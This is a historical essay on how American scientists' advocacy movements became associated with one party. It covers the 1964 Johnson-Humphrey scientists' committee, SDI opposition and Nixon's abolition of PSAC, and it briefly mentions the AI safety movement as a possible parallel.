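# When Scientists' Advocacy Movements Become Tied to One Political Party

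## What does it mean for a scientists' movement to become partisan?

A scientists' movement is an organised effort by scientists and engineers to change public policy by appealing to their expertise. American scientists have mounted several since 1945, on issues including nuclear weapons, missile defence and climate change, and the public has sometimes come to see such a movement as one party's ally. The same could happen to the AI safety movement, which consists of researchers, organisations and funders who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including by seeking regulation.

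On 6 October 1964, 38 scientists, engineers and physicians, ten of them Nobel laureates, visited President Lyndon Johnson at the White House to pledge support for his election campaign. They represented Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey, a group that claimed more than 50,000 members. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks at a Meeting of "Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey"*, told them that "science transcends partisanship", even though they had come to endorse him. At a rally the group sponsored the following week, every speaker argued that Johnson's Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, was unfit to be president, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Leading Scientists Support Johnson Hoffmann Aims* (1964).

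Twenty years later, scientists campaigned against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), the missile defence research programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that by May 1986 some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged to do no SDI research. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose it. They mentioned neither party and backed no candidate, but their campaign, like the earlier one, put large numbers of scientists publicly at odds with a leading Republican.

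### Entanglement, politicization, polarization and sorting

Partisan entanglement means that the public widely sees a movement as belonging to one party, whether or not the movement chose that. A movement can therefore be entangled even if it has members in both parties, and it can avoid entanglement if nobody has noticed or cared that nearly all its members vote Democratic.

Politicization is broader than partisanship. Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, uses the word for a process in which people challenge established practices and institutions so persistently and effectively that these become sites or objects of politics. That process need not involve parties. In 1953, for example, Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of commerce ousted Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after the bureau's staff had found a battery additive to be useless. Martin (2025), in *Political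 currents*, describes how scientists' societies organised a pressure campaign that had Astin securely back in his post by the autumn. One physicist described their task as to "stay out of politics" while protesting against political interference. They could hardly stay out altogether, since the affair went to Senate hearings. But Martin gives no sign that anyone saw them as an arm of the Democratic Party, and the Republican senator who chaired the hearings told Astin he would like him as a friend.

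Polarization is growth in the distance between the parties' positions, while partisan sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, illustrates sorting with an imaginary electorate of 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (30 liberals and 70 conservatives) and 100 independents, all moderates. If the 30 conservative Democrats and the 30 liberal Republicans swap parties, every Democrat is a liberal and every Republican a conservative, but nobody has changed an opinion and the electorate still contains 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives.

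Fiorina grants that sorting alone pulls the two parties apart, because a party that loses its conservatives becomes more liberal. A widening gap between Democrats and Republicans in a poll is therefore weak evidence that opinions have moved, since the same gap appears when people only switch parties. Fiorina uses "polarization" without a qualifier only to mean that the public's political middle is shrinking, and he argues that this has not happened. In a later essay, *Once More unto the Breach*, he finds Americans' positions on several issues centrist in both 1984 and 2020. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, disagrees and argues that ordinary voters have polarized too.

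Politicians and activists usually sort by party first, and attentive voters follow. Voters can take a long time to act on an elite cue, which is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about which side of an issue the party is on. In Fiorina's example, abortion, delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but Democrats and Republicans among the public began to separate only after 1992. So people in Washington may see a movement as tied to one party long before voters divide over its cause.

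### Four routes into entanglement

A scientists' movement becomes partisan most plainly when it endorses a candidate. The scientists of 1964 did this knowingly, though many of them thought it fell short of joining a party. Garfield (1964), a member of the Pennsylvania committee for Johnson, wrote in *Committee of scientists and engineers for Johnson and Humphrey* that the committee had Republican, Democratic and independent members and took no partisan position on local candidates. Physics Today's *Physicists and the elections* reported that two years later quite a few physicists were insisting they had never been Johnson partisans and had joined the Democrats only to keep Goldwater out. That may well have been true, but they had still lent their names to a Democratic campaign.

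Scientists can also become entangled in party politics by opposing a programme that a president has made his own, because his supporters may hear criticism of the programme as criticism of him. In the case of SDI, opposition to the programme was separable from opposition to Reagan. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 physicists drawn at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Of these, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% thought it was a step in the right direction. Physics Today reported that only 28% called themselves Republicans, but 47% approved of Reagan's general performance. At least 18% of the sample therefore approved of Reagan without thinking SDI a step in the right direction. Hostility to him cannot explain those physicists' doubts, though it may have contributed to other physicists' opposition.

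A scientists' movement may be partisan in the sense that its members tend to vote for one party. In 1966, officials of both parties agreed that physicists alone would elect a Congress "somewhat more Democratic" than the general population would. That lean has since grown much stronger. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* (Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues, 2022) examined federal records and found that Republicans received about 40% of the money given by university and college employees between 1984 and 2000, but less than 10% by 2021. It also cites a 2009 Pew survey in which 55% of scientists identified as Democrats, 32% as independents and 6% as Republicans. The donation figures probably overstate how lopsided scientists' opinions are, because donors are an unusually political minority and the records before 2002 do not separate scientists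 from other campus staff, but the shift toward Democrats is clear.

Opponents can make a movement look partisan by labelling it that way. In *The Politics of Some Scientists*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly accused SDI's critics of passing off political opinions as science. She never mentions the Democrats, but she does speak of a "rather-Red-than-dead lobby". Such a label can become more believable when there is a counter-expert group, meaning an organisation of credentialed experts formed to dispute what most experts in a debate are saying. If some physicists support a programme and others oppose it, an onlooker may conclude that politics explains the difference. Supporters of SDI had a group of this kind by 1986, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, with about 90 signatories. Scientists may also seem partisan even if nobody labels them. *Public perception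 of scientists* cites research in which people were more likely to assume that scientists who spoke on a polarised issue belonged to the political group associated with that issue.

Endorsement is the only one of these routes that a movement plainly chooses. Scientists who attack a weapons programme choose their target, but the president decides how much of his own standing to stake on it. A lopsided membership results from thousands of separate decisions, and opponents choose what to call the movement. A movement that refuses to endorse candidates can therefore still become tied to a party by the other routes. It also gives up access, such as the hour with the president that the scientists who endorsed Johnson got. Whether such access justifies an endorsement depends on how much harm the endorsement does.

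### Scientists in politics from 1945 to 1963

American scientists were active in politics for well over a decade before many of them acted along party lines. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger 2011) describes a small group of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it, to share information about it with the Allies, and to put nuclear energy under international civilian control after the war. They failed to prevent the bomb's use. In November 1945, veterans of the project founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, by its own account in *Our History*.

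The early FAS spent much of its effort on a dispute over who would control atomic energy at home. Congress was considering the May-Johnson bill, which provided for military oversight of nuclear policy, and scientists became political activists against it, as The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. Congress instead passed an act that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, though international control was never achieved. FAS says it was instrumental in creating the commission. Briggle is more careful in *Federation of American Scientists*, where he calls the commission a major success for civilian control but says the federation's own impact is hard to assess.

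The next few years were bad for politically active scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* acknowledges that the FBI compiled many files on the early FAS, some of whose members had held left-leaning views before the war. The label "communist" threatened scientists in those years, and Democrats had as much reason to fear it as Republicans. Physicists also fell out over the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller wanted to build it, but Hans Bethe and many other Manhattan Project veterans did not. In 1954 the government stripped Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, of his security clearance. Briggle thinks the case damaged scientists' influence generally because it attacked their reputation for trustworthiness and independence.

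Scientists regained influence through White House advisory posts after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He then upgraded an existing advisory body into the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which advised presidents until 1973, when Richard Nixon abolished it after quarreling with his scientists. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, describes its members under Eisenhower as politically moderate and bipartisan, and repeats a report that at least half were Democrats. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign while still serving on the Republican president's committee. Kennedy then made him science adviser.

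Members of PSAC pressed Eisenhower for a ban on nuclear tests. He was receptive, and had brought in moderates partly because they favoured arms control more than Teller did. Negotiations stalled after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but many of the advisers stayed on under Kennedy, and Wiesner played a key part in securing the 1963 treaty that banned some kinds of nuclear test. This is about the best example of scientists keeping a policy alive after the presidency changed parties. Wang gives the scientists only part of the credit, because moderates in both parties then agreed about fighting the Cold War and scientists were useful to that fight.

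Scientists were meanwhile beginning to organise along party lines. In 1959 the Democrats, then out of the White House, set up an advisory committee on science and technology, and the Republicans later formed a comparable group. The physicist Leo Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962 to raise money for Senate candidates who favoured arms control. Military commentators noticed the trend. That October, *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) urged readers to treat scientists' political advice as no more authoritative than anyone else's.

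### Four measures of durability

Durability here covers four separate outcomes: survival of the organisation, access to government under either party, survival of the policy, and trust among both parties' supporters. A movement can achieve some without the others because each depends on different people. Members and donors sustain the organisation, and presidents and their staffs grant access. A policy lasts unless Congress or an agency undoes it, and trust depends on the public. An attack on a Republican president might well bring in money from Democrats but lose the movement its access to the White House.

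These outcomes diverged widely in the early history of FAS. Civilian control of atomic energy remained law, but the federation that had campaigned for it shrank from roughly thirty chapters in the 1950s to two by 1970. In 1969 it had a budget of about $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff. It recovered after 1970 under a new president, Jeremy Stone, who was its only employee for five years. Some of the decline may have come from another kind of success. Briggle notes that FAS had to adjust its role as the government brought in more scientists.

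Partisan differences in trust in scientists do not always predict support for research funding. Pew Research Center (2026) finds a far wider gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust in scientists than before the COVID-19 pandemic, yet majorities in both parties still consider government investment in research worthwhile. Kellogg Insight's *Which Political Party Provides More Funding for Science?* (2025) describes a study in the journal *Science* that contradicts the presumption that Democratic lawmakers have supported science funding and Republicans have not. From 1980 to 2020, the average science and research account received about $150 million more when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives than when Democrats did, according to PsyPost's *A 40 year study finds higher science funding under Republicans*. Those figures end in 2020, so they do not show whether lower Republican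 trust has affected budgets since.

### Few cases and no control group

The effects of partisanship on a scientists' movement are hard to determine because there are only a handful of American cases and no record of what would have happened had the scientists behaved differently. After the 1964 election, for example, scientists largely withdrew from presidential campaigning. The journalist Daniel Greenberg, quoted in The New Atlantis (2004), says that no later candidate frightened them as Goldwater had and that many had misgivings about mixing science with party politics. The first explanation implies that the endorsement did no lasting harm and that scientists might have campaigned again had they been alarmed again. The second points to a drawback of taking sides. Physicists who spoke to Physics Today in 1966 supply another reason, since they had turned against Johnson mainly over the war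 in Vietnam.

A scientists' movement can also look partisan because a party has already turned against it. Kaurov and colleagues argue that the collapse in scientists' donations to Republicans owes more to changes in the Republican Party's attitude to science than to changes in scientists. If they are right, people may blame the movement's partisanship for hostility that came first.

In September 1964, FAS discussed Goldwater's views on nuclear weapons in its newsletter, *Nuclear Weapons in Campaign* (1964), under a standing notice that the contents were not official FAS policy unless marked as such. FAS was much more cautious than Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey was in the same weeks, but it was nearly defunct five years later, so caution evidently did not guarantee survival. Comparing the two groups helps only a little, though, because a committee formed to elect a president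 has little reason to exist after he wins.

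## What did scientists do in the 1964 election, and what was left two years later?

On 13 August 1964 a group of scientists announced that they had formed the committee Scientists and Engineers for Johnson. It later added Hubert Humphrey's name, as Johnson had not yet picked him as his running mate. According to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the organisers included George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, and Jerome Wiesner, who had held the same post under Kennedy. More than forty professors, scientists and company executives joined them.

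Accounts differ over who started the group. The New Atlantis wrote forty years later that an unnamed member of Johnson's family had launched it. Neither FAS nor The Harvard Crimson mentioned a relative in 1964. The Crimson counted seven Harvard professors, three of them Nobel laureates, among the founding members. The accounts are compatible, because a relative could have started the group and left eminent scientists to announce it. If The New Atlantis is right, the president's own circle partly created the group, and its founding was less spontaneous than it looked.

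By October the group claimed 50,000 members and had an office in Washington and an executive director, Donald MacArthur. It raised about half a million dollars, roughly four times what supporters of the Council for a Livable World gave to Senate candidates that year. It paid for newspaper advertisements and thousands of radio advertisements, and published a booklet called *The Alternative Is Frightening*. Four decades later, in a book review for the London Review of Books, the journalist Daniel Greenberg thought that no later mobilisation of American scientists in an election had matched it.

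The group itself sent the invitations to the White House meeting of 6 October. Six days beforehand, MacArthur (1964) telegraphed the biochemist Arthur Kornberg that the visitors would tell the president how much the country needed his "enlightened policies" to continue, and would discuss how to strengthen national programmes in science, technology and health. So the scientists went both to endorse a candidate and to discuss their own field, and Johnson had prepared remarks that suited both purposes. He spoke of government support for research on a scale unparalleled in history and promised to keep American science second to none.

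### The case against Goldwater

Goldwater had made several statements about nuclear weapons that scientists could object to. At a news conference in October 1963 he proposed cutting American ground forces in Europe by at least a third and compensating by letting NATO commanders use tactical nuclear weapons in an emergency, such as a massive surprise attack by the Soviet army. He later limited this authority to NATO's supreme commander, but he also called the smaller nuclear weapons "conventional". Greenberg recalls that Goldwater talked of lobbing a missile into the men's room of the Kremlin, and that veterans of the Manhattan Project were especially alarmed.

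The scientists' first argument was about policy. Goldwater's proposal would have ended the president's exclusive control over the use of nuclear weapons, and their statement of principles called for keeping it.

They also argued that Goldwater himself could not be trusted with such weapons. In a widely broadcast radio discussion, Kistiakowsky called him "clearly unqualified to be trusted with the great powers of the Presidency", according to a 2002 American Scientist review of Greenberg's history of science policy. Wiesner told the group's Harvard rally, which The Harvard Crimson covered, that Goldwater believed a nuclear war was inevitable within the century. He said a president who believed that, and who found the strain of avoiding war unbearable, "might just decide to get it over". Kistiakowsky added that the thought of Goldwater's advisers horrified him.

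The policy argument against Goldwater was weaker than it sounded. Time's *The Fear & the Facts* (1964) reported that Johnson had already delegated some authority over nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had before him. Under top-secret plans, NATO's supreme commander could use the weapons in certain emergencies, such as if the president was incapacitated or communications with Europe broke down. FAS told its members about similar reports and said that neither side had defined its position very clearly. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner had both worked in the White House for presidents who, by Time's account, had made such arrangements. Goldwater may still have wanted to delegate more authority than Johnson did.

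Time's report did not weaken the argument about Goldwater's character, but physicists and chemists had no special knowledge of his character. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner had at least watched presidents make decisions about nuclear weapons. Most of the group's 50,000 members had not, and when they called Goldwater unfit, they lent the prestige of science to a judgement that any attentive voter could make.

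This was also the judgement the Democrats most wanted voters to make. The Democratic National Committee ran a television commercial in which a countdown ended in a nuclear explosion and Johnson's voice warned of the stakes. Time magazine considered the control of nuclear weapons the decisive issue of the campaign and thought it was ruining Goldwater's chances. A voter who heard the scientists on the radio and then saw the commercial would have had little reason to see them as separate campaigns.

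The scientists also had a less frightening argument, about research money. Garfield made it in Chemical & Engineering News, many of whose readers belonged, as he did, to the American Chemical Society. He wrote that most scientists hoped the government would shift funds from development to basic and medical research. He thought Johnson and Humphrey would do so, while Goldwater had no position beyond a general opposition to federal spending. He denied that self-interest explained the scientists' support, arguing that those who worked on weapons would have done better under Goldwater. That is a fair defence of the weapons researchers, but it does not cover medical researchers or Garfield himself, an information scientist who praised Humphrey for his long interest in scientific information.

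### Was the group bipartisan?

FAS and the student who led the new committee's Harvard section both called the committee bipartisan. There was some basis for this. The two best-known organisers had served presidents of different parties, and Garfield's Pennsylvania committee claimed Republicans, Democrats and independents as members. Johnson reminded his visitors that many of them had worked for Republican as well as Democratic administrations.

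Service under Eisenhower is poor evidence of Republican sympathies, however, since many of his science advisers were Democrats. Garfield didn't say how many members were Republicans. Even if half the group had been, they had joined it to elect a Democrat. Its name made that clear, as did its campaign button, which appears in DocsTeach's *Scientists Engineers, Johnson Humphrey* (1964). The moderator opened the Harvard rally by reading a telegram from the president.

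FAS was bipartisan in a different sense that summer. It presented statements on a proposed NATO nuclear force, ballistic missile defence, and chemical and biological warfare to both parties' conventions. It was not perfectly even-handed, because it gave the Democrats three more proposals, on arms control, the United Nations and space, and described these as natural continuations of Democratic policy. But a Republican could have adopted the first three statements without changing sides, whereas Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey asked Republicans only to vote for the other party's candidate.

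Some readers of Chemical & Engineering News had objected when the magazine reported the committee's formation on 24 August. Judging by Garfield's reply, they complained that it was covering a political event. Garfield suggested that they were frustrated because Goldwater had no similar committee. That may have been true of some, but a chemist could also have voted for Johnson and still wanted election news kept out of a professional magazine. Whatever their motive, these readers saw the committee as part of an election campaign, despite its claim to have members from both parties.

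### The scientists who backed Goldwater

Scientists had begun to organise for Goldwater, although Garfield wrote as though they had not. FAS reported that in late September the Republican National Committee was preparing to turn a group of Goldwater's advisers into a Task Force on Science, Space and the Atom. Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, headed it, and its members included Edward Teller, the chemist Willard Libby, Shields Warren and an army general, Arthur Trudeau. A separate organisation, Citizens for Goldwater, had recruited ten members for a planned committee of 40 to 50 prominent scientists and engineers. Science News published *Scientists for Goldwater* (1964) on 17 October.

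These numbers were small beside 50,000, though the comparison is a little unfair because Goldwater's side sought a panel of eminent people while Johnson's enrolled anyone who would join. The eminent scientists divided partly along the lines of their earlier dispute over the hydrogen bomb, and arms control had kept Teller and many Manhattan Project veterans apart since then. Scientists who trusted in stronger weapons were therefore already split from those who wanted to limit them, and the election gave each side a party's candidate to support.

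### Physicists turn against Johnson

Johnson won 61% of the vote and carried 44 states. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, this was the largest popular-vote margin in American history until then. The scientists probably did not decide an election won by so much, although they may have helped cement Goldwater's reputation. The Harvard rally suggests one limit on their influence. The Crimson's reporter observed that none of the speakers was trying to convince anyone, because the audience already agreed with them.

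Two years later Physics Today asked what had become of Johnson's supporters among physicists. It found that they had "largely repudiated" the administration, though this was an impression based on reports from politically informed scientists around the country, not a poll. Many physicists expressed surprise at being asked whether they were still enthusiastic about Johnson. One department head said he had supported Johnson because he "didn't want to see the trees defoliated in Vietnam", which had since happened.

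They objected mainly to the war's continued escalation and to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops. Some also disliked Johnson's manner, and one Nobel laureate complained that he ran things by the seat of his pants. Others said Johnson wanted scientists to approve science policy without helping to make it.

Another complaint concerned research money, and it bore directly on what Garfield had promised. In June 1966 Johnson told research officials to work out what their programmes were yielding in healthier lives, and asked how much research they were doing purely for its own sake. John Fischer, the editor of Harper's, described the episode in a column that FAS reprinted, and said the administration had also announced a slight cut in research funds, the first in many years. The budget was still close to $16 billion, so the cut was hardly a disaster for science. But scientists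 who had voted for a shift towards basic research now had a president who wanted practical results.

Wiesner later recalled that government scientists had quarrelled with Johnson before the war, when he was vice-president. In an interview with Kistiakowsky, published in The Harvard Crimson as *Presidential Advisors*, he said most of them had opposed the crash programme to send people into space, which Johnson championed. Wiesner had also opposed the supersonic airliner that Johnson wanted. Kistiakowsky thought Johnson saw the scientific community as being against him, and Wiesner replied, "Because we were." Vietnam made the tension much worse, and the president's science advisory committee ended up with less influence on military technology under Johnson than under Eisenhower or Kennedy.

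This is strong evidence about access to government, since Wiesner and Kistiakowsky had led the campaign for Johnson and had every reason to notice if he gave scientists more access in return. Their group backed the winner, provided half a million dollars' worth of campaigning and met him at the White House, yet the scientists who advised him still lost influence. The endorsement did not prevent that loss, though it may not have caused it, since Wiesner traced it to earlier disputes. *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, repeats a story that Johnson personally struck out research projects because the researchers opposed the war, but reports only that he "is said to have" done so.

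According to Bridger, Kistiakowsky opposed the war but felt obliged to help design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration, hoping it would reduce the fighting. Military leaders instead used the work to increase the fighting. Kistiakowsky became disillusioned, and he and a few other advisers resigned quietly, without joining the protests spreading across university campuses.

### Why the coalition came apart

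The scientists' 1964 statement of principles set out aims beyond defeating Goldwater. It committed them to limiting the arms race and eventually ending it through disarmament with safeguards. It also called for more exploration of the oceans and the earth's crust, and for a space programme that gave more weight to human benefits. Johnson had not abandoned the most important of these aims. In October 1966 FAS saw encouraging signs that the United States and the Soviet Union were nearing agreement on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

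The principles, at least as FAS summarised them, did not mention Vietnam, and the group would have found it hard to agree on the subject. Bridger points out that many science advisers had welcomed the strategy of Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, because it relied less on massive nuclear retaliation and more on flexible, non-nuclear forces. The same strategy was put into practice in Vietnam. Once the war expanded, she finds, scientists' reactions ranged from protest to fervent support. In 1964 people who would later disagree about the war could still work together against Goldwater, whose rise had kept them from discovering their other disagreements. After he lost, they no longer had that reason to overlook their differences, and their programme did not cover what to do when the president they had backed escalated a war.

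The campaign had succeeded for the physicists who only wanted to keep Goldwater out, and none of those quoted in Physics Today wished he had won. But they had used their public standing to support Johnson, whose later conduct they could not influence. They could hardly threaten to withdraw their support, because he already had their votes.

The former supporters went in several directions. Many organized around issues and signed appeals asking Johnson to bar chemical weapons in Vietnam or to prevent the spread of nuclear arms. One such appeal appears in the FAS Newsletter's *Letter to President on CB Weapons* (1966). Its signers warned that the large-scale use of anti-crop and supposedly non-lethal chemical weapons in Vietnam set a dangerous precedent. The FAS Council supported the letter, though it was not an official FAS statement. Scientists of any party could sign it, and its signers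 were criticizing a Democratic president.

Others stayed in the Democratic Party and tried to change it or win office. A New Jersey group chaired by the physicist George Yevick ran four insurgent candidates in the 1966 primaries, including two physicists and a biologist. The most successful was Winston Bostick, head of physics at the Stevens Institute of Technology, who won 41% of the Democratic vote for a House seat. He wrote to hundreds of physicists for money and received $604 from 51 of them.

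In Illinois the physicist Cameron Satterthwaite raised about $3,000 in a similar way for his own House campaign. He had been active in FAS, and colleagues expected him to attack the administration over Vietnam. He told Physics Today that doing so would be politically unrealistic in a district of farm and labour voters. Scientists who signed appeals did not have to make that compromise. Neither man raised anything close to what scientists had given to stop Goldwater, though a House race was bound to attract less money than a presidential campaign.

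### The Republicans recruit professors

The Republican Party continued to seek scientists' support. Its national committee had set up an arts and sciences division around 1960, and the division grew quickly after Goldwater's defeat. By late 1966 it had several thousand professors and researchers. About a third of them were physical scientists, and most of the rest were political scientists. They wrote speeches and position papers for Republican candidates and appeared on the radio. Libby, who had advised Goldwater, was campaigning on radio and television for Ronald Reagan, then running for governor of California.

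The division's director admitted that he was unlikely to win over scientists who had deserted the Democrats, and hoped instead to find academics who already leaned Republican. Even so, this recruitment is evidence that the 1964 campaign had not permanently tied science to the Democrats. Within two years, the party that scientists had opposed was asking for their help, when its liberal wing wanted to attract academics. According to Physics Today, the Democrats had long taken scientists' support for granted.

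### Greenberg's two explanations

Greenberg attributed scientists' later withdrawal from presidential campaigns to misgivings about party politics and the lack of another candidate as frightening as Goldwater. Elsewhere he described the misgivings as "morning-after remorse" among the elders of science once Johnson had won. The campaign's leaders then argued that Goldwater had been a one-off threat and vowed never to run such a campaign again.

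The evidence from 1966 gives only limited support to the idea that scientists felt remorse. The physicists who spoke to Physics Today complained about Johnson, and none of the complaints it printed was about mixing science with elections. The magazine found physicists surprisingly active in politics for a year without a presidential contest. Greenberg was writing about the senior figures who ran the campaign, and they may well have felt differently from the physicists who were out canvassing. Much of the unease may also predate 1964. Fischer wrote in his 1966 column that the overwhelming majority of scientists had never wanted any part of politics and tended to regard it as sinister, if not dirty. If so, scientists briefly set aside their distaste for politics to oppose Goldwater, and it returned after he lost.

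That fits Greenberg's other explanation better. So does the fact that some scientists, alarmed by George W. Bush's policies, campaigned for John Kerry in 2004, though on a smaller scale than in 1964. Scientists would evidently still join a presidential campaign when alarmed, despite any vow their elders had made. But the two explanations are hard to separate fully, because a scientist with strong misgivings would need a more frightening candidate to overcome them.

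Greenberg does not think the misgivings were wise. In an essay for the American Physical Society, he argues that scientists have made themselves marginal in Washington by staying out of elections, while doctors and lawyers gain from the money and organisation they put into politics. He points out that more than half a million people with doctorates in science and engineering were working in the United States in 2000, but only four of them were members of Congress. He grants that this is largely because a laboratory career prepares people poorly for politics, which would have been true whatever scientists had done in 1964.

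## Why did Nixon abolish the President's science committee?

In January 1973 Richard Nixon abolished PSAC, his science advisory committee, along with the White House office that supported it. His quarrel with the scientists was mainly about two projects, a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner, and they had started fighting the missile system while Johnson was still president. There is little evidence that Nixon, a Republican, was punishing scientists for campaigning for a Democrat in 1964.

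### Missile defence under Johnson and Nixon

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. PSAC was sceptical from the start, and Eisenhower, after consulting its members, turned down an Army proposal to deploy an ABM system. Kennedy attacked him for this during the 1960 campaign, but once Kennedy was in office, his own science advisers talked him out of deploying one. In 1967 Robert McNamara brought every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to meet Johnson, and all but the serving research director told him not to deploy a system (Primack and von Hippel, *Advice and Dissent*, 1974).

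Johnson went ahead with missile defense anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior Democrats in Congress were pressing him, and Nixon, who hoped to run for president, threatened to use the issue against him in the 1968 election. Four days later, McNamara announced a "light" system to stop Chinese missiles. Primack and von Hippel thought its real purpose was to protect Johnson from the Republicans, and called it "a Republican-oriented system".

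After failing to persuade the president, some of the advisers turned to the public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published an article in *Scientific American*. They argued that an attacker could cheaply overwhelm Johnson's system with decoys, and that building it would threaten the stability of nuclear deterrence. The Defense Department cleared the article only because they insisted. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin later described the article as a public summary of work done on PSAC panels. Both men had sat on the committee, but neither was a member in 1968, according to the list in the American Institute of Physics history *United States. President’s Science Advisory Committee*.

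On 14 March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, which was basically Johnson's system under a new name, with the missile sites moved away from suburbs whose residents had objected to them. Senate hearings ran through 1969 and 1970, and all four former science advisers (Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Donald Hornig, who had served Johnson) testified against Safeguard. Bridger places their testimony in 1970. Primack and von Hippel write that Killian and Kistiakowsky testified in March 1969, before Nixon had taken a position, against what was still Johnson's plan. Both accounts may be right, since the two men could have testified more than once.

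The administration struggled to find independent scientists on its side. When a senator challenged Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, to name some, Laird sent a list of eight. The subcommittee invited four and three came, including Edward Teller, but none tried to rebut the technical objections. At the American Physical Society's 1969 meeting, 76% of the 1,216 physicists who voted in a poll opposed Safeguard. An activist group ran the poll, so opponents were probably more likely to vote, but the margin was large.

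### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Nixon also inherited the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that Kennedy had committed the government to developing in 1963. Early in 1969 Nixon ordered two reviews. A panel under Garwin, who rejoined PSAC that year, conducted one of them and recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon nevertheless approved the project in September and kept Garwin's report secret.

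Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had also advised against the aircraft. He now told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision. He wrote to another congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical.

Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned his report in public. In 1970 he told them that Boeing had repeatedly failed to meet its specifications and that the government had loosened them each time. He also said that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited individual members of Congress while serving on PSAC. That December the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the plane, and Congress ended the project a few months later.

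The fight over the supersonic transport (SST) crossed party lines. Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport* names two Democrats from Washington State, the home of Boeing, as the aircraft's chief defenders in the Senate. Democrats also led the opposition, but the Republican senator Charles Percy joined them, and Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, wanted to keep the SST out of his state. Barry Goldwater accused the scientists of scare tactics and said that some of the same people had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In the passage that Primack and von Hippel quote, he doesn't mention the scientists who campaigned against him in the 1964 presidential election.

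### Two withdrawn appointments and the end of PSAC

In 1969 Nixon revoked the appointment of Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, to head the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Long had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) under Kennedy and Johnson and opposed the antiballistic missile (ABM) system. Scientists protested, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that Nixon would end up with "trained seals" as advisers. Nixon then offered Long the job again, but Long refused. A year later, by Bridger's account, Nixon withdrew the same job from George Hammond, a Caltech chemist who had taken part in a protest against the invasion of Cambodia.

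The federation complained, correctly, that the government was choosing scientists on political grounds. Those grounds were the two men's views on missile defence and the war. Bridger does not report that anyone objected to their party.

PSAC's members learned in the autumn of 1972 that they had been dismissed. Stever (2002), who then ran the NSF, recalls in his memoir chapter *Tumult* that he arrived late at a meeting on how the committee could improve its relations with the president. The members were already leaving, and the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired."

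On 12 January 1973 George Shultz, the treasury secretary, told Stever that Nixon would also abolish the White House Office of Science and Technology, and that the NSF would take over many of its functions. Over lunch the next day Stever told Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the government still needed something like PSAC. They ruled this out. Nixon announced the plan two weeks later, and Congress, which had 60 days to react, let it take effect with little comment.

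### The case for revenge over 1964

Nixon's staff could easily have seen the opposition to Safeguard as Democratic politics. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner had led the campaign for Johnson, and both were now testifying against a Republican president's programme. Primack and von Hippel cite Anne Cahn's finding that scientists for and against the ABM differed strikingly in general political outlook. According to Stever, the White House hated even the name PSAC.

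But neither Stever, who dealt with Shultz and Ash in person, nor Bridger, who wrote about the committee's end, cites a document in which Nixon's staff gave party loyalty or the 1964 election as a reason for abolishing it. Such a document may exist in Nixon's papers. Without it, the claim rests on some of the same people appearing in both stories.

The committee's membership also counts against the idea that Nixon abolished it because of 1964. On AIP's list, everyone whose term ran into 1973 had joined in 1969 or later. Kistiakowsky had left in 1963 and Wiesner in 1964. One of the last members was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat who had worked for Kennedy and Johnson before he worked for Nixon. Nixon also kept PSAC for his whole first term, which would be odd if he had held 1964 against it.

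### Dissent, Vietnam and a committee in decline

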